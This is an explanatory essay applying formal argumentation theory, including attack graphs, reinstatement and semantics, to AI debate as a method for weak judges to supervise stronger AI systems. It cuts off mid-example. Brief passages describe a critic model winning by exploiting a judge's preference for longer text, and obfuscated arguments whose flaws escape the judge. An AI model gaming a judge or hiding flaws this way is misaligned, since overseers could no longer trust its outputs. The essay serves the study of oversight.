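# When chains of rebuttal between AI debaters settle on a stable verdict

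## AI debate, attack graphs and three meanings of settling

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could never have found the answer alone can still follow an argument about it. Formal argumentation theory, a branch of logic and AI research that is older than the proposal, represents arguments as points and rebuttals as arrows between them, and gives rules for deciding which arguments can be accepted. The theory helps determine when a chain of rebuttals in an AI debate has settled anything, and in what sense.

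### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five steps. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

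In the paper's example, two debaters argue over where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. Because the judge's confidence can reverse like this, it does not end the debate. The debate ends when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind.

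The formal rules also cap the number of statements, but reaching the cap is very little evidence that further statements wouldn't help. A resignation is much stronger evidence because it comes from a strong debater with every reason to go on.

A debate follows a single line of argument. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is far too large to show to anybody. Irving and colleagues argue that one path through the tree, picked by two strong opponents, is evidence about the rest, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them play once. (With ideal debaters the method reaches every question in a large complexity class called PSPACE, a result that matters later for exchanges with no natural end.)

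In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training: the system has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly honest, the system stays that way during deployment, and the deployment setting tolerates some errors. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, though they think better techniques are within reach.

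### Keeping only the attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to build a theory from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that the other's government is blocking negotiations because it refuses to recognise his own. The second answers that the refusal is mutual. So far, neither can claim victory without damaging his own case. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, Dung observes, the first speaker has the last word.

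The theory then drops the content and inner structure of each argument and keeps only which arguments attack which. The result is an attack graph, usually called an "abstract argumentation framework" in the literature, which consists of a set of arguments and the attack relation between them. The quarrel becomes a graph with three arguments and three attacks. The two complaints about recognition attack each other, and the charge of terrorism attacks the second speaker's complaint.

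This drastic simplification turned out to be very general. Dung showed that several established systems for reasoning from incomplete information are special cases, along with some solution concepts from game theory, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) builds methods for language models on the same definitions. But Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, warn against taking the theory for a complete account of arguing. Somebody has to construct the arguments and work out which attacks which before the theory applies, and afterwards work out which conclusions the surviving arguments support.

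Much of the difficulty in applying attack graphs to AI debate is in constructing the graph. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model, with one copy solving a mathematics problem and another criticising the solution. In the shortest version, a weaker model gave its verdict right after the critique. If every critique counted as an attack, the critic would always win, since nobody answers it. This nearly happened in preliminary runs with no length limit, where the critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won on almost all problems. When critiques were capped at 150 words or fewer, the training worked, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer than it could with no critic. A judge therefore has to decide which statements are attacks, and that decision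 must already have been made before an attack graph can be drawn.

A set of arguments has no internal attacks if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if it has no internal attacks and defends all its members. An admissible set is therefore a position that does not undermine itself and contains an answer to every objection to it in the graph. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to attack each other or need defending.

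Labels describe the same situation argument by argument. An accepted argument is labelled *in*, which is allowed only if all its attackers are *out*. An argument with no attackers meets this condition automatically. An argument is *out* if at least one of its attackers is *in*, and the rest are *undecided*. Calling every argument undecided would break neither rule, so the theory also needs a standard for when arguments may be left undecided. This standard, called a semantics, determines which sets of arguments in a graph a reasoner may accept together. Each of those sets is called an extension. The grounded extension is the most cautious of the common choices and grows outwards from the arguments that nothing attacks.

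### A patch and its objections

Suppose an AI system has written a patch for a database, and two debaters argue over whether it is safe to install. Four arguments come up, in this order:

- A: The patch is safe, because all tests pass.
- B: The tests do not cover concurrent writes (two processes changing the same data at once).
- C: An analyser, a program that inspects code for faults, checked concurrent writes.
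- D: The analyser ran on an older version of the code.

Each argument attacks the one before, but the attacks differ in kind. The tests still have the gap that B describes, and C attacks only the inference that the gap is a reason to doubt the patch. The graph omits this difference and shows only an arrow from C to B.

To find the labels, start from the argument that nothing attacks and work backwards.

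| Arguments stated so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | | | |
| A, B | out | in | | |
| A, B, C | in | out | in | |
| A, B, C, D | out | in | out | in |

After C is added, the admissible sets are the empty set, {C} and {A, C}, because C defends A by attacking B. After D is added, they are the empty set, {D} and {B, D}, none of which contains A.

In an unbranched chain like this one, the last argument is always labelled "in", and the labels alternate from there back to A, so A is in whenever the number of arguments is odd. Whoever sets the cap on statements therefore decides the outcome, because the patch is accepted with a cap of three and rejected with a cap of four.

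Real debates are less mechanical, but having the last move does seem to help. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two game-playing programs could see a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not. They took turns revealing single pixels, four in all, with one program arguing for the true digit and the other trying to mislead. When the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance, the honest program won 51.0% of games if it moved first and 68.4% if it moved second and so had the last move. When the liar did have to commit, the gap was smaller, with the honest program winning 83.8% of games moving first and 86.7% moving second. Revealing pixels is only loosely comparable to rebutting arguments, but designers of debates between language models also worry about the effect of speaking order. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments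 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write each round simultaneously because earlier work had found that taking turns can tilt a judge towards the second speaker.

### Ended, definite, stable

People who call an argument settled may mean that the exchange is over, that it produced a clear result, or that the result would hold up if someone reopened the argument. The chain from A to D shows that an argument can be settled in one of these senses but not in another.

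Whether an exchange ends depends on its rules and on how much the debaters have to say. It may reach a length limit, one side may resign, or both may run out of arguments. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, a debate ended after the critique, or in another version after one rebuttal, even if either side had more to say. An exchange can also end without a result. If Dung's quarrel stops after two statements, the graph contains two complaints that attack each other. A cautious reasoner leaves both undecided, while a bolder one may accept either, but not both.

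The rules of AI debate hide such cases because the judge must name a winner. Irving and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A debater may argue that the question is too hard to resolve, and the judge should reward that claim if it survives the opponent's reply. They illustrate this with a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who wins a longer game. Alice claims that the game will take too long to decide, then plays to delay her loss while Bob plays to finish quickly. If she hasn't lost by move 100, she has proved her point. They acknowledge that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nobody can know.

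A verdict is definite when the opening argument is labelled in or out and no other label is possible under the chosen semantics. Whether a verdict is definite depends only on the graph and the semantics. In each row of the table, the verdict on A is definite and is the same under all the usual semantics.

A verdict is stable if no argument or attack that could still be added would change it. Stability therefore depends on the full graph, which contains every argument that could be stated on the question, and not just on the transcript graph, which contains the arguments stated so far. If the debaters stop after C, A is definitely in, but adding D would reverse the verdict. Anyone who looked up the version number in the analyser's log could have raised D, but no one could tell from the three-argument graph that it exists. If the code that handles writes did not change between the two versions,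 somebody can answer D by saying so, and A is back in.

A verdict can also become stable long before the debate ends. Suppose the opponent had opened with a script that corrupts the database every time anyone runs it on the patched code. If no possible argument attacks the script, A is out for good, however long the debaters keep arguing about the analyser.

A resignation therefore carries weight because it is the debater's own estimate that the verdict is stable. A better debater might have found D, so the estimate can be wrong. Buhl and colleagues discuss a harder case, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with the computing power available. The decisive rebuttal is then in the full graph, but it will not appear in the transcript however well the debaters play.

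Argumentation theory already uses the word "stable" in a different sense. A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and together attack every argument outside the set. In the graph of A, B and C, the set {A, C} is a stable extension because the only argument outside it is B, and C attacks B. The verdict on A is nevertheless unstable, since adding D overturns it and makes {B, D} the stable extension. Whether a set is a stable extension depends on one fixed graph, so it may stop being one when the graph grows.

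Theorists of AI debate use the word in another way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into sub-claims. The breakdown counts as stable if small errors in the sub-claims would not overturn the claim. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If the debater says that exactly 50 do, the case is fragile, because a single misjudged paper would flip the result, and the opponent can win by pointing this out. If the debater says that two thirds do, about one in six of the 99 papers would have to be misjudged before the majority disappeared. This test covers mistakes in evidence already presented, not new arguments such as D.

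### Acceptance and truth

All these labels are relative to a graph. Labelling A "in" means that A survives among these arguments and attacks, not that the patch is safe. Suppose the analyser did run on the current code, and D rests on a misread date. D is false, but nobody has challenged it, so D is in and A is out. If D is true, A is still out, but the patch may be perfectly sound, because only one argument for its safety has failed. A debater who set out to show that the patch is dangerous has not yet given any reason to think so, although a judge who must choose between "safe" and "dangerous" may well award that debater the win.

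Judges sometimes reach the wrong verdict after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of the same language model. Accuracy rose substantially, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong, even though those debates had finished and produced a winner.

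Even a verdict on the full graph could be false. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too large to run, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same outputs as this process, and also that the process's outputs are true for most tasks. The second claim could fail even if the first held. A false claim might win because a key term changes meaning between branches of the argument, and judges who see only the ends of branches would miss the change. Some true claims might lose because nobody can spell out the case for them. Buhl and colleagues think this is a particular risk in AI research, where a good researcher's sense of what to try next often comes from having seen many examples and may be hard to defend step by step.

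## How a rebutted argument is restored

When C rebuts B in the patch debate, A becomes acceptable again, even though nobody has offered new support for it. Argumentation theorists call this reinstatement. The labels in the patch table came from working backwards along a chain, which is easy when the chain has one end and no branches. Dung's general method works on any attack graph and uses only one function.

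### Building the grounded extension in stages

For any set of arguments S, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Dung called F the characteristic function of the graph. F(S) can include arguments that are not in S. An argument without attackers belongs to F(S) for every S, including the empty set.

To build the grounded extension, apply F to the empty set, then to the result, and carry on until nothing changes. For the graph of A, B and C, the stages are:

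- F(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, while A and B have attackers that the empty set cannot attack.
- F({C}) = {A, C}. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing changes, so the process stops.

Adding D changes the result from the first stage:

- F(∅) = {D}.
- F({D}) = {B, D}. D attacks C, which is B's only attacker.
- F({B, D}) = {B, D}.

C never enters, because D attacks it and nothing attacks D. A never enters either, because only C could have removed B.

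In a finite graph the process always stops. If S lies inside a larger set T, then T attacks everything S attacks, so T also defends everything S defends, which means F(S) lies inside F(T). The empty set lies inside F(∅), so F(∅) lies inside F(F(∅)), and so on. The sets therefore never shrink. The process ends at the first stage that adds nothing. Each stage before that adds at least one argument, so a graph with n arguments has at most n such stages.

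No stage can accept two arguments if one attacks the other. Suppose x and y are both in F(S), and x attacks y. Since S defends y, some member of S attacks x. Since S also defends x, some member of S attacks that member. So S already contained an attack between its own members. The empty set contains no attacks, so no later stage does either.

A complete extension is a set of arguments that has no internal attacks and contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest one. If E is any other complete extension, the empty set lies inside E, so F(∅) lies inside F(E), which is E itself. The same holds at every later stage. Any position that contains everything it defends must therefore include the grounded extension.

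The philosopher John Pollock reached the same result by a different route in 1987, as Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, explain. Leaving aside arguments that defeat themselves, Pollock starts with every argument in at level 0. An argument is in at the next level if no argument that is in at the current level attacks it. Pollock finally accepts the arguments that stay in from some level onwards. The four-argument patch debate goes like this:

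| Level | Arguments that are in |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | B, D |
| 4 | B, D |

A drops out, returns, and then drops out permanently. Dung proved that this procedure gives the grounded extension when no argument defeats itself, and that one application of F amounts to two of Pollock's steps. The first step removes every argument the current set attacks. The second admits every argument whose attackers have all been removed.

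### Reinstatement labellings

The labelling rules given so far let a cautious reasoner label every argument undecided. *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* (Caminada, 2006) prevents this by making both rules apply in both directions, so that an argument must be in if all its attackers are out. A labelling that obeys these two-way rules is called a reinstatement labelling.

A, B and C have only one possible labelling, because C has no attackers and so cannot be undecided. Two arguments that attack each other have three, since either can be accepted and the other rejected, or both can be undecided. An argument that attacks itself can only be undecided.

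Caminada treats each labelling as a reasonable position. Other people may disagree with it, but anyone who holds it can answer questions about any part of it by pointing to another part. He proved that these positions correspond one to one with the complete extensions. The choice between semantics then becomes a choice between positions:

| Which reinstatement labellings to keep | Resulting semantics |
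|---|---|
| All of them | Complete |
| The one with the most undecided | Grounded |
| Those with as much as possible in | Preferred |
| Those with nothing undecided | Stable |

Accepting as many arguments as possible and rejecting as many as possible both lead to the preferred extensions, because any labelling that accepts more than another also rejects more. The grounded labelling accepts and rejects the fewest.

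### From chains to trees

Labels alternate along an unbranched chain, so the opening argument stands exactly when the number of successive rebuttals is even. Adding a rebuttal to the end of the chain flips the label of every earlier argument.

Parity is of little use once the exchange branches. Suppose the opponent of the patch adds a second objection to A:

- E: The tests used a much smaller database than the real one.

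C still answers B, but nothing answers E, so A is out. The proponent replies to E:

- G: The developers also ran the tests on a full copy of the real database.

A is back in. Then D arrives, discredits the analyser, and brings B back, so A is out again. This time the proponent can give B a different answer:

- H: A stress test of the current code ran thousands of concurrent writes without an error.

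D rebuts C, C rebuts B, and B rebuts A. If these three rebuttals were the whole graph, A would be out. But H also rebuts B, and D has no bearing on H. B is therefore out because of H alone, and A is in even though C has failed.

In a tree like this one, where each argument attacks only the one it replies to, an argument stands if every attack on it has at least one successful answer. Any other answers the proponent gives can fail.

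This asymmetry makes a defence much smaller than the tree that contains it. Suppose every argument has three possible rebuttals and there are four rounds of rebuttal. The full tree has 121 arguments. To show that A stands, a proponent needs to deal with 25 of them: A, its three attackers, one answer to each attacker, the nine attacks on those answers, and one answer to each of those attacks. A debate that follows a single line of rebuttal covers five. A judge can infer something about the other 20 from those five only if the opponent chose its strongest attack at every turn, which is why Irving and colleagues rely on strong debaters.

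### Why graphs without cycles give definite verdicts

A cycle is a path of attacks that leads back to where it started. Dung proved that a finite graph without cycles has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, so the standard semantics all give the same result.

Each argument can be numbered by the length of the longest path of attacks that ends at it. This number is finite because no path can return to an argument it has already passed. Arguments numbered 0 have no attackers, so they must be in. Every other argument has a higher number than all of its attackers, so if arguments are labelled in increasing order, its attackers' labels are already known and determine its label. The argument is out if any attacker is in, and in if every attacker is out. No argument is therefore left undecided.

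There is therefore only one reinstatement labelling, so cautious and bold reasoners agree. It leaves no argument undecided, so the accepted arguments form a stable extension. Both steps of the proof require a finite graph without cycles, because no argument in a cycle can be labelled first and an infinite chain of rebuttals has no last argument from which to start.

The clearest condition that guarantees a definite verdict is that the attacks form no cycle, and a debate designer can impose it easily. If the rules let each statement attack only earlier statements, every arrow in the transcript graph points backward and no cycle can form. The rules then have to ignore any attack that an earlier statement makes on a later one. This can be artificial, since two statements such as "the patch is safe" and "the patch is dangerous" contradict each other whichever comes first.

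A graph with a cycle can still give a definite verdict. In Dung's example of a quarrel between two countries, the two speakers' complaints attack each other. The first speaker's charge of terrorism also attacks the second speaker's complaint, and nothing attacks that charge, so the first speaker's complaint is in under all the standard semantics.

The theorem doesn't make a verdict stable, since adding D to the patch debate reverses the verdict on A without creating a cycle.

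### Cases where restoration seems wrong

The theory so far assumes that an argument should be restored once the arguments attacking it are defeated. The philosopher John Horty disputed this in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), where he criticised two formal systems for legal argument. Henry Prakken, who had built one of those systems with Giovanni Sartor, replied in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*.

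Horty's best-known kind of example concerns a bird called Tweety. The first argument is that Tweety flies because it is a bird. The second is that it doesn't fly, because it is a penguin. The third is that it does fly, because it is a magic penguin. The third argument defeats the second and so restores the first, yet Tweety flies because of the magic, not because it is a bird. The conclusion is still right, so one could overlook this.

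In another of Horty's cases the conclusion is wrong too. Suppose that Jeff has just joined department X at Microsoft, and consider three arguments:

- Jeff is a millionaire, because Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- Jeff has less than half a million, because new Microsoft employees tend to have less than that.
- Jeff has at least half a million, because new employees in department X have at least that.

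More specific information takes priority, so the second argument attacks the first and the third attacks the second. Reinstatement then restores the first argument and its conclusion that Jeff is a millionaire. But nothing known about new employees in department X suggests that they have more than half a million.

Horty objects only to what Prakken calls direct reinstatement, in which all three arguments conflict in their final conclusions. If somebody identified Tweety as a penguin during a blizzard, the bad visibility is a reason to distrust the identification. In that case, Horty does not object to restoring the argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird. The patch debate is closer to the blizzard case, since C takes away B's force without concluding that the patch is safe.

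Prakken agrees that we should not conclude that Jeff is a millionaire, but he thinks the problem is that the graph leaves out an attack. Being new at Microsoft supports a low estimate of Jeff's wealth, and it also makes the generalisation about all employees a poor guide to him, which is a separate attack on the first argument. The argument from Jeff's department counters only the low estimate, because he is still a new employee. Once the graph includes both attacks, the first argument stays rejected, and the conclusion that Jeff has at least half a million is still accepted.

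Prakken also gives cases with the same structure in which restoration seems right. John says the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, a more credible witness, says the suspect did not kill the victim. Al, more credible still, says the suspect did kill the victim. Once Al has discredited Bob, there seems to be no reason left to ignore John. A rule that banned direct reinstatement would give the wrong result in this case.

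A harder example from Horty has four arguments about whether Larry is rich. Larry is a public defender, so he is a lawyer, and lawyers are rich, but public defenders are not. He also lives in Brentwood, where people are rich, but he rents there, and people who rent there are not. Each argument that he is rich loses to a more specific argument that he isn't, but it also conflicts with the other argument that he isn't. Every argument therefore has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Horty would discard the two losing arguments as soon as they lose, before they can interfere with the others, and conclude that Larry is not rich. Prakken gets the same answer by adding two attacks, one against applying the generalisation about lawyers to public defenders and the other against applying the generalisation about Brentwood residents to tenants.

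Prakken's reply seems right about the logic, but it relies on somebody noticing the missing attack, and the chain of three arguments alone doesn't show that anything is missing. Prakken warns against adjusting the representation until it gives the desired answer, and calls for general principles about when a specific fact blocks a broader generalisation. He thinks these principles depend on the subject. In statistical reasoning, information about the more specific group usually overrides information about the broader one, while reasons for a longer or shorter prison sentence may outweigh one another.

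Some software now requires whoever builds an argument to address certain exceptions in advance. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents LARA, a language in which people or AI agents write out research claims with their evidence and the objections to them. A person or agent arguing from a controlled experiment, for example, must answer set questions about randomisation, sample size and whether the result holds elsewhere, or the checking program rejects the argument. The checker then computes the grounded extension, so an objection can defeat an argument and a reply to the objection can restore it.

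In one example, the claim is that a new method improves accuracy. In the first run, nobody answers the question of whether the result holds elsewhere, and the checker reports a gap in the claim's support. The second run includes an answer, but also a declared attack based on a failed experiment, in which the improvement disappeared when the data changed. The checker then reports the claim as defeated. Recording the failed experiment without declaring an attack would not have defeated the claim, because the checker counts only declared attacks. The checker also cannot tell whether the formal version of a claim matches the original sentence, so it would still miss an exception that the set questions don't cover and the author doesn't raise.

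### How people treat a restored argument

Prakken was sceptical of appeals to intuition in this debate. He argued that logicians' theories bias their intuitions, and that other people may not understand the pattern they are asked to judge. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tried measuring what people do.

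Researchers approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. Each person read six sets of arguments. One set began with the argument that a car would halt because its battery was not working. The attack was that the battery had been changed that day, so it was working. The defence was that the garage had been closed, so nobody had changed the battery. For each set, participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), once with the argument alone, once with the attack added, and once with the defence added as well.

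Average confidence started at 5.9, fell to 4.0 after the attack and rose to 5.2 after the defence, recovering a little under two thirds of the loss. In the formal theory, the first argument is accepted again as fully as before the attack. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that hearing one objection makes people think of others, which the defence does not answer.

The study's own check on its materials suggests another possible reason. A separate group of 18 people rated the conclusions of the attacking arguments, with and without the defending arguments. Adding the defence lowered confidence from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". This left people roughly undecided about the attack, but the labelling rules restore an argument only when its attacker is labelled "out".

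A second experiment, with 47 people, compared one defending argument with two that attacked each other as well as the objection. For example, one defender was that Cody is not a bird because Cody is a rabbit, and the other was that Cody is not a bird because Cody is a cat. With two such defenders, the grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, while preferred semantics restores the original argument whichever defender is accepted. People's confidence recovered about as much as it did with one defender, which counts against grounded semantics as a description of how people reason.

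Rahwan and colleagues concluded that software that argues with people may do better not to mention an objection, even one it can answer. If judges of AI debates react the same way, a debater that raises and answers the weaknesses in its own case will be less persuasive than if it had left them out.

A larger sample showed the same partial recovery. *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, by Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, reports three experiments, each with 130 recruits, excluding those who did not finish. In the first, which repeated the original design online, average confidence was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and defence. The other two tested whether recovery is incomplete because an unexpected objection makes people think of further ones. Showing all three arguments at once should have removed the surprise, but the average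 rating was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. Telling people the relevant general rules beforehand raised their ratings before the attack and after the defence, but the gap between the two remained similar. Neither result supports the explanation, although everyone saw or read the original argument first, so the order may have affected the ratings.

People may also have been judging a different graph from the one the experimenters intended. Before the main experiment in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) showed pairs of arguments, including those of Rahwan and colleagues, to 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation. Rahwan and colleagues had intended some of the attacks to be one-way, but only 17% of the students' responses and 44% of the experts' treated them that way. Most treated them as running in both directions.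 If the closed garage and the new battery attack each other, grounded semantics leaves both of them and the original argument undecided. Lower confidence would then be consistent with the formal theory.

For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments whose attacks people had mostly read as intended. They asked 130 students to judge each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, first alone, then in a group discussion, and then alone again. Preferred semantics predicted the final answers better than grounded semantics. But the study used only three patterns of attack, and in the one with two rival defenders, grounded semantics was bound to predict badly if people restored the argument at all.

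They ran a wider test in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019), giving 61 students a story about buried treasure on an island, where islanders gave directions and called one another untrustworthy. The test used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, which covered many more patterns, and each came with a diagram of the attacks. Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of the final answers, preferred semantics 68.4%, and CF2, a semantics designed to handle odd-length circles of attacks better, 75.5%. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Some students seemed to use a simple strategy that grounded semantics predicted very well, and others a more demanding one closer to CF2.

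The same experiment tested reinstatement more directly by comparing each student's verdict on an argument with that student's own verdicts on its attackers. In 86.7% of cases the verdict fitted the labelling rules, under which an argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, and rejected if at least one is accepted. Most people can evidently apply these rules when they know which arguments attack which. The students had a diagram showing the attacks, but a judge reading an AI debate has to work them out from the text. The pilot studies suggest that even experts often disagree with an argument's author about the direction of an attack.

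## Arguments that attack one another in a circle

In the patch debate so far, D attacks C and nothing attacks D. Now suppose the debaters disagree about which version of the code the analyser checked. The analyser's report gives the current version number, and the proponent of the patch bases C on it. The server's log gives an older number, and the opponent bases D on that. At least one of the records is wrong, so C and D attack each other. C still attacks B, and B still attacks A.

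The procedure that builds the grounded extension starts with arguments that have no attackers, and here every argument has one. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and all four arguments are undecided. A and B are not part of the dispute over the version number, but they are undecided too because B's label depends on C's, and A's depends on B's.

The rule that lets each statement attack only earlier ones would break the circle. D came last, so its attack on C would count but C's attack on D would not, and A would be out. If the opponent had produced the log first and the proponent had answered with the report, A would be in. The rule gives a definite verdict, but one that depends on the speaking order rather than the evidence.

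### Rival verdicts on the patch

This graph has three complete extensions, which are sets without internal attacks that contain exactly the arguments they defend. They are the empty set, {A, C} and {B, D}. C defends itself against D by attacking it, and defends A by attacking B. D defends both itself and B by attacking C. The set {C} is admissible but not complete, since it defends A without containing it.

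A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. {A, C} and {B, D} are both preferred extensions, but the empty set is not. Both are also stable extensions, because each set attacks every argument outside it. C attacks B and D on behalf of the first set, and in the second set B attacks A and D attacks C.

| Complete extension | A | B | C | D | Also |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
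| Empty set | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | grounded |
| {A, C} | in | out | in | out | preferred, stable |
| {B, D} | out | in | out | in | preferred, stable |

Every finite graph has at least one preferred extension, because one can start from the empty set and enlarge it until no larger admissible set contains it. Every stable extension is preferred, because it attacks every argument outside it, so none can be added without conflict. Some graphs with odd cycles have preferred extensions that are not stable.

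Baroni and colleagues describe an argument's overall status by listing every label that a semantics allows it to have. For A, the list is "undecided" under grounded semantics, "in" and "out" under preferred and stable semantics, and all three labels under complete semantics. So none of the four semantics gives a definite verdict on A.

One more argument could break the tie. If a third record showed that the log was wrong, and nothing attacked that record, D would be out and A would be in under all of these semantics.

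### Credulous and sceptical judges

A judge faced with several extensions needs a policy for combining them. A credulous judge accepts any argument that belongs to at least one extension, and a sceptical judge accepts only those that belong to all of them. In *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*, Dunne and Bench-Capon describe a credulously accepted argument as one that can be believed, and a sceptically accepted argument as one that anyone who believes anything must believe.

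Using preferred extensions, a credulous judge accepts all four arguments in the patch debate and a sceptical judge accepts none. The credulous result is peculiar, as the standard example discussed in Horty's *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (2002) illustrates. Richard Nixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he is not. A credulous judge endorses both conclusions but not their conjunction, because no single extension contains it. The judge could instead pick one extension and stick to it. Horty thinks people often do this and that it can be sensible, but two judges with the same evidence may then pick different extensions.

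Choosing a policy is like setting a burden of proof. If a faulty patch would do far more harm than a delay, the judge should require A to be in every extension before approving the patch. The credulous test suits a weaker question, such as whether B is serious enough to investigate.

A sceptical judge who refuses to accept A does not accept B either, but a judge who must name a winner will probably count the refusal as a win for the opponent.

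### Conclusions that survive either way

Suppose the quarrel over the analyser never came up, and the proponent answers B in two other ways:

- J: The database carries out writes one at a time, so two processes never change the same data at once.
- K: In a trial of the patch, processes made thousands of concurrent writes, and all of them came out right.

J and K contradict each other, so they attack each other. Each also attacks B, which attacks A. The preferred extensions are {A, J} and {A, K}, so a sceptical judge who uses them accepts A. The grounded extension is again empty. Rahwan and colleagues tested this pattern with the rabbit and the cat.

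Baroni and colleagues describe a more cautious option called ideal semantics, which accepts the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension. Here that set is empty, because the two extensions share only A, and A alone cannot defend itself against B.

Logicians call a conclusion "floating" when every extension supports it, but each by a different argument. (A is a slight variant, since the same argument survives with different defenders.) Logicians widely assumed that a sceptical reasoner should accept such conclusions. In Horty's counterexample, a man's parents are both dying, and each has half a million dollars. He can reserve a yacht with a large deposit, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother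 is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Neither sibling has ever been known to be wrong.

Both letters imply that the man will get half a million, but Horty thinks he should not risk his deposit. One sibling must be mistaken, so it is easy to imagine that both are, and that the father's money will go to the brother and the mother's to the sister. Horty adds that it would be reasonable to trust the brother if only he had written. If the sister's letter lowers the man's confidence at all, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument.

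Some people objected that the example works only because the deposit is large, and that with a deposit of one dollar the man should pay. Horty answered that logics of this kind would then have to grade conclusions by how well the evidence supports them, whereas traditionally a conclusion either follows or doesn't.

Prakken replied much as he had on reinstatement, by looking for a missing attack. If one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, the contradiction is a reason to doubt both. Once the graph includes that reason as an attack on each testimony, nothing supports the conclusion that the suspect is the killer. But in other cases the conflict gives no reason to doubt either argument. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. This conflict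 doesn't make generalisations about birthplaces and names less reliable. Since the Dutch and Norwegians both tend to like ice skating, he probably does too.

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, tried to determine when floating conclusions are acceptable. They collected ten examples, judged the floating conclusion acceptable in four, and found that none of five simple explanations fitted all the examples. They propose accepting floating conclusions by default and rejecting them on either of two grounds. The first is that the conflict discredits the sources, as with the siblings and the witnesses. The second is that there is a plausible middle possibility from which the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, if Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow, it may well be orange. One can still conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue, but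 not that it is a primary colour.

They based their sorting of the examples on informal questioning, mostly of academics, and they doubt that a formal system could easily capture the influence of stakes and context. Even courts treat the same facts differently. If a man has stolen jewellery in his car, and he either stole it or knowingly bought it from a thief, a German court can convict him of the lesser crime, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which one he committed.

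Under either of their tests, a judge should not accept A on the strength of J and K. Both could be false, for instance if the database does allow concurrent writes but the trial produced none. The same debater also stated both, so at least one of that debater's statements is false. An attack graph does not record who stated what, so a judge who takes the verdict from the graph alone will miss that J and K came from the same debater. Horty's preferred filter, which accepts only arguments that belong to every extension, rejects the yacht conclusion but still accepts A. To reject A as well, a judge needs grounded or ideal semantics, or an explicit attack on J and K.

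Prakken adds that, before deciding, a real judge who heard the two witnesses would ask whether they had heard a sound. In the basic debate game the judge only reads, so the question comes up only if a debater sees an advantage in raising it.

### Circles of odd length

When C and D attack each other, the judge can at least choose a side. Bench-Capon (2016), in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, gives an example in which even that is impossible. Mary says that what John is saying is false, John says the same of Robin, and Robin says the same of Mary. Call the arguments for believing them X, Y and Z:

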